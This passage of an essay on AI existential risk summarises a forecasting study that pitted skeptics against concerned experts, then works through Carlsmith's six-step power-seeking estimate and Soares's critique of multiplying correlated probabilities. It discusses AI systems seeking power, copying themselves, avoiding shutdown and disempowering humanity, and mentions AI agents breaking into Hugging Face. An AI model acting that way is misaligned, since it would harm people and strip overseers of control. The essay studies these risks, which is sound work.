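In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and it published the results in 2024. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts on AI or related subjects. All eleven members of the concerned group were experts on AI or related subjects. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

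The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's case well.

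The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow that gap by an expected 1.2 points, or about 5%.

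That figure is an average over possible answers, so a particular discovery could still change people's minds. A question with a 10% chance of closing half the gap, and no effect otherwise, would also have an expected effect of 5%. The skeptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities than to theory. They made their forecasts three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and that incident is much closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have seen in 2023.

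Much more of the disagreement concerned the longer term. The groups differed on how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Apart from timing, these are roughly the conflict, power and adaptation assumptions. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics accepted something close to the first stated premise and still put the risk more than a hundred times lower than the concerned group did.

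### What happens when one factor is halved

To see how much a rejected premise matters, one needs an estimate with numbers for the separate steps. The best known comes from Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he first made public in 2021 while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that are better than the best people at some tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how having power over people would help them. He estimates the chance of each step by 2070, supposing that the earlier steps have happened:

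1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
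6. The loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. The steps do not match the six premises of the one-line argument exactly. The first two cover capability and agency, the third is about steering, the fourth is mostly about conflict, and the fifth combines power with adaptation. Carlsmith also considers adaptation at the fourth step, where he expects smaller failures to give people some warning.

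If Drexler convinces a reader that services can do most of what agents could do, and the reader cuts the second factor from 80% to 40%, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving any other factor would have the same effect, so a critic can halve the estimate without attacking the weakest step. A reader who began with a much higher estimate would still have a lot to worry about after halving it.

Even a confident rejection can leave a substantial risk. A critic who is 90% sure that one premise is false, but accepts all the others as certain, should still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. To show that the risk is tiny, a critic must be extremely sure of one objection or have good objections to several premises. Where the table shows that a critic is silent on other premises, we can't tell how much danger that critic would see if their main objection turned out to be wrong.

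Carlsmith tells readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the steps, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small increases in the steps can produce a doubling like this. If the first five factors rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the overall estimate is about 10.4%, although no factor rises by more than 12 percentage points.

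### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate depends too much on his method. He points out that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near one half. Multiplying *n* such steps gives about 1/2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. For a three-step version of the argument, Soares offers probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, whose product is about 77%.

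One source of error is correlation between the steps. Carlsmith's method allows for it in principle, because each factor is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. But people find it hard to imagine having learned that several doubtful things are true, and to revise their other beliefs to match.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are four steps, and that you think two pictures of AI are equally likely. If the first picture is right, each step has a 90% chance. If the second is right, each has a 30% chance. Each step taken alone then has a 60% chance, and multiplying four of these gives about 13%. But the true figure is the average of the two pictures:

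½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.33.

The first method is wrong because each step that happens is evidence for the first picture. After one step happens, you should raise your estimate of the chance of the next from 60% to 75%, and after two, to 84%.

The other source of error is leaving out some routes to catastrophe. A catastrophe could happen even if one of the six steps did not, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith admits this and calls his estimate a lower bound, which he would raise by perhaps a percentage point or two. He also leaves out catastrophes that do not involve an AI seeking power, so the risk of gradual disempowerment by obedient machines would add to his figure.

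Soares also objects to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. He suggests that survival might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly argues that Carlsmith should ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid one. The concerned group in the forecasting study also began its account of its position by saying that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right," according to a commenter on the institute's summary.

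Carlsmith replies that some arguments do have many necessary steps. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, he thinks you should multiply the probabilities of the steps. He thinks the argument about AI has at least two or three necessary steps however it is worded, because people must build the systems, fail to make them safe and then fail to stop them. He also doubts that Soares's three conditions are all necessary for survival. If making AI safe is easy, people might do it in less than 20 years, or without an especially competent research community.

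Carlsmith's three-step version, with factors of 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the length of the chain made no difference, because he had deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions. His response to Soares on correlation is more informative, because he was sympathetic to the idea that a world in which AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage would be more likely to end in complete disempowerment than he had assumed. Raising the fifth factor from 40% to 80% would by itself raise the total to about 10%.

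I think Soares is right that carelessly multiplying the probabilities of correlated steps can give a result that is far too low, but correlation doesn't always help the pessimist's case. In the example with two pictures of AI, a critic might find evidence against one step that also shows the second picture is correct. The chance of all four steps would then fall from 33% to 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. This is a much larger fall than halving one factor would produce, because the same evidence lowers the probability of every step.
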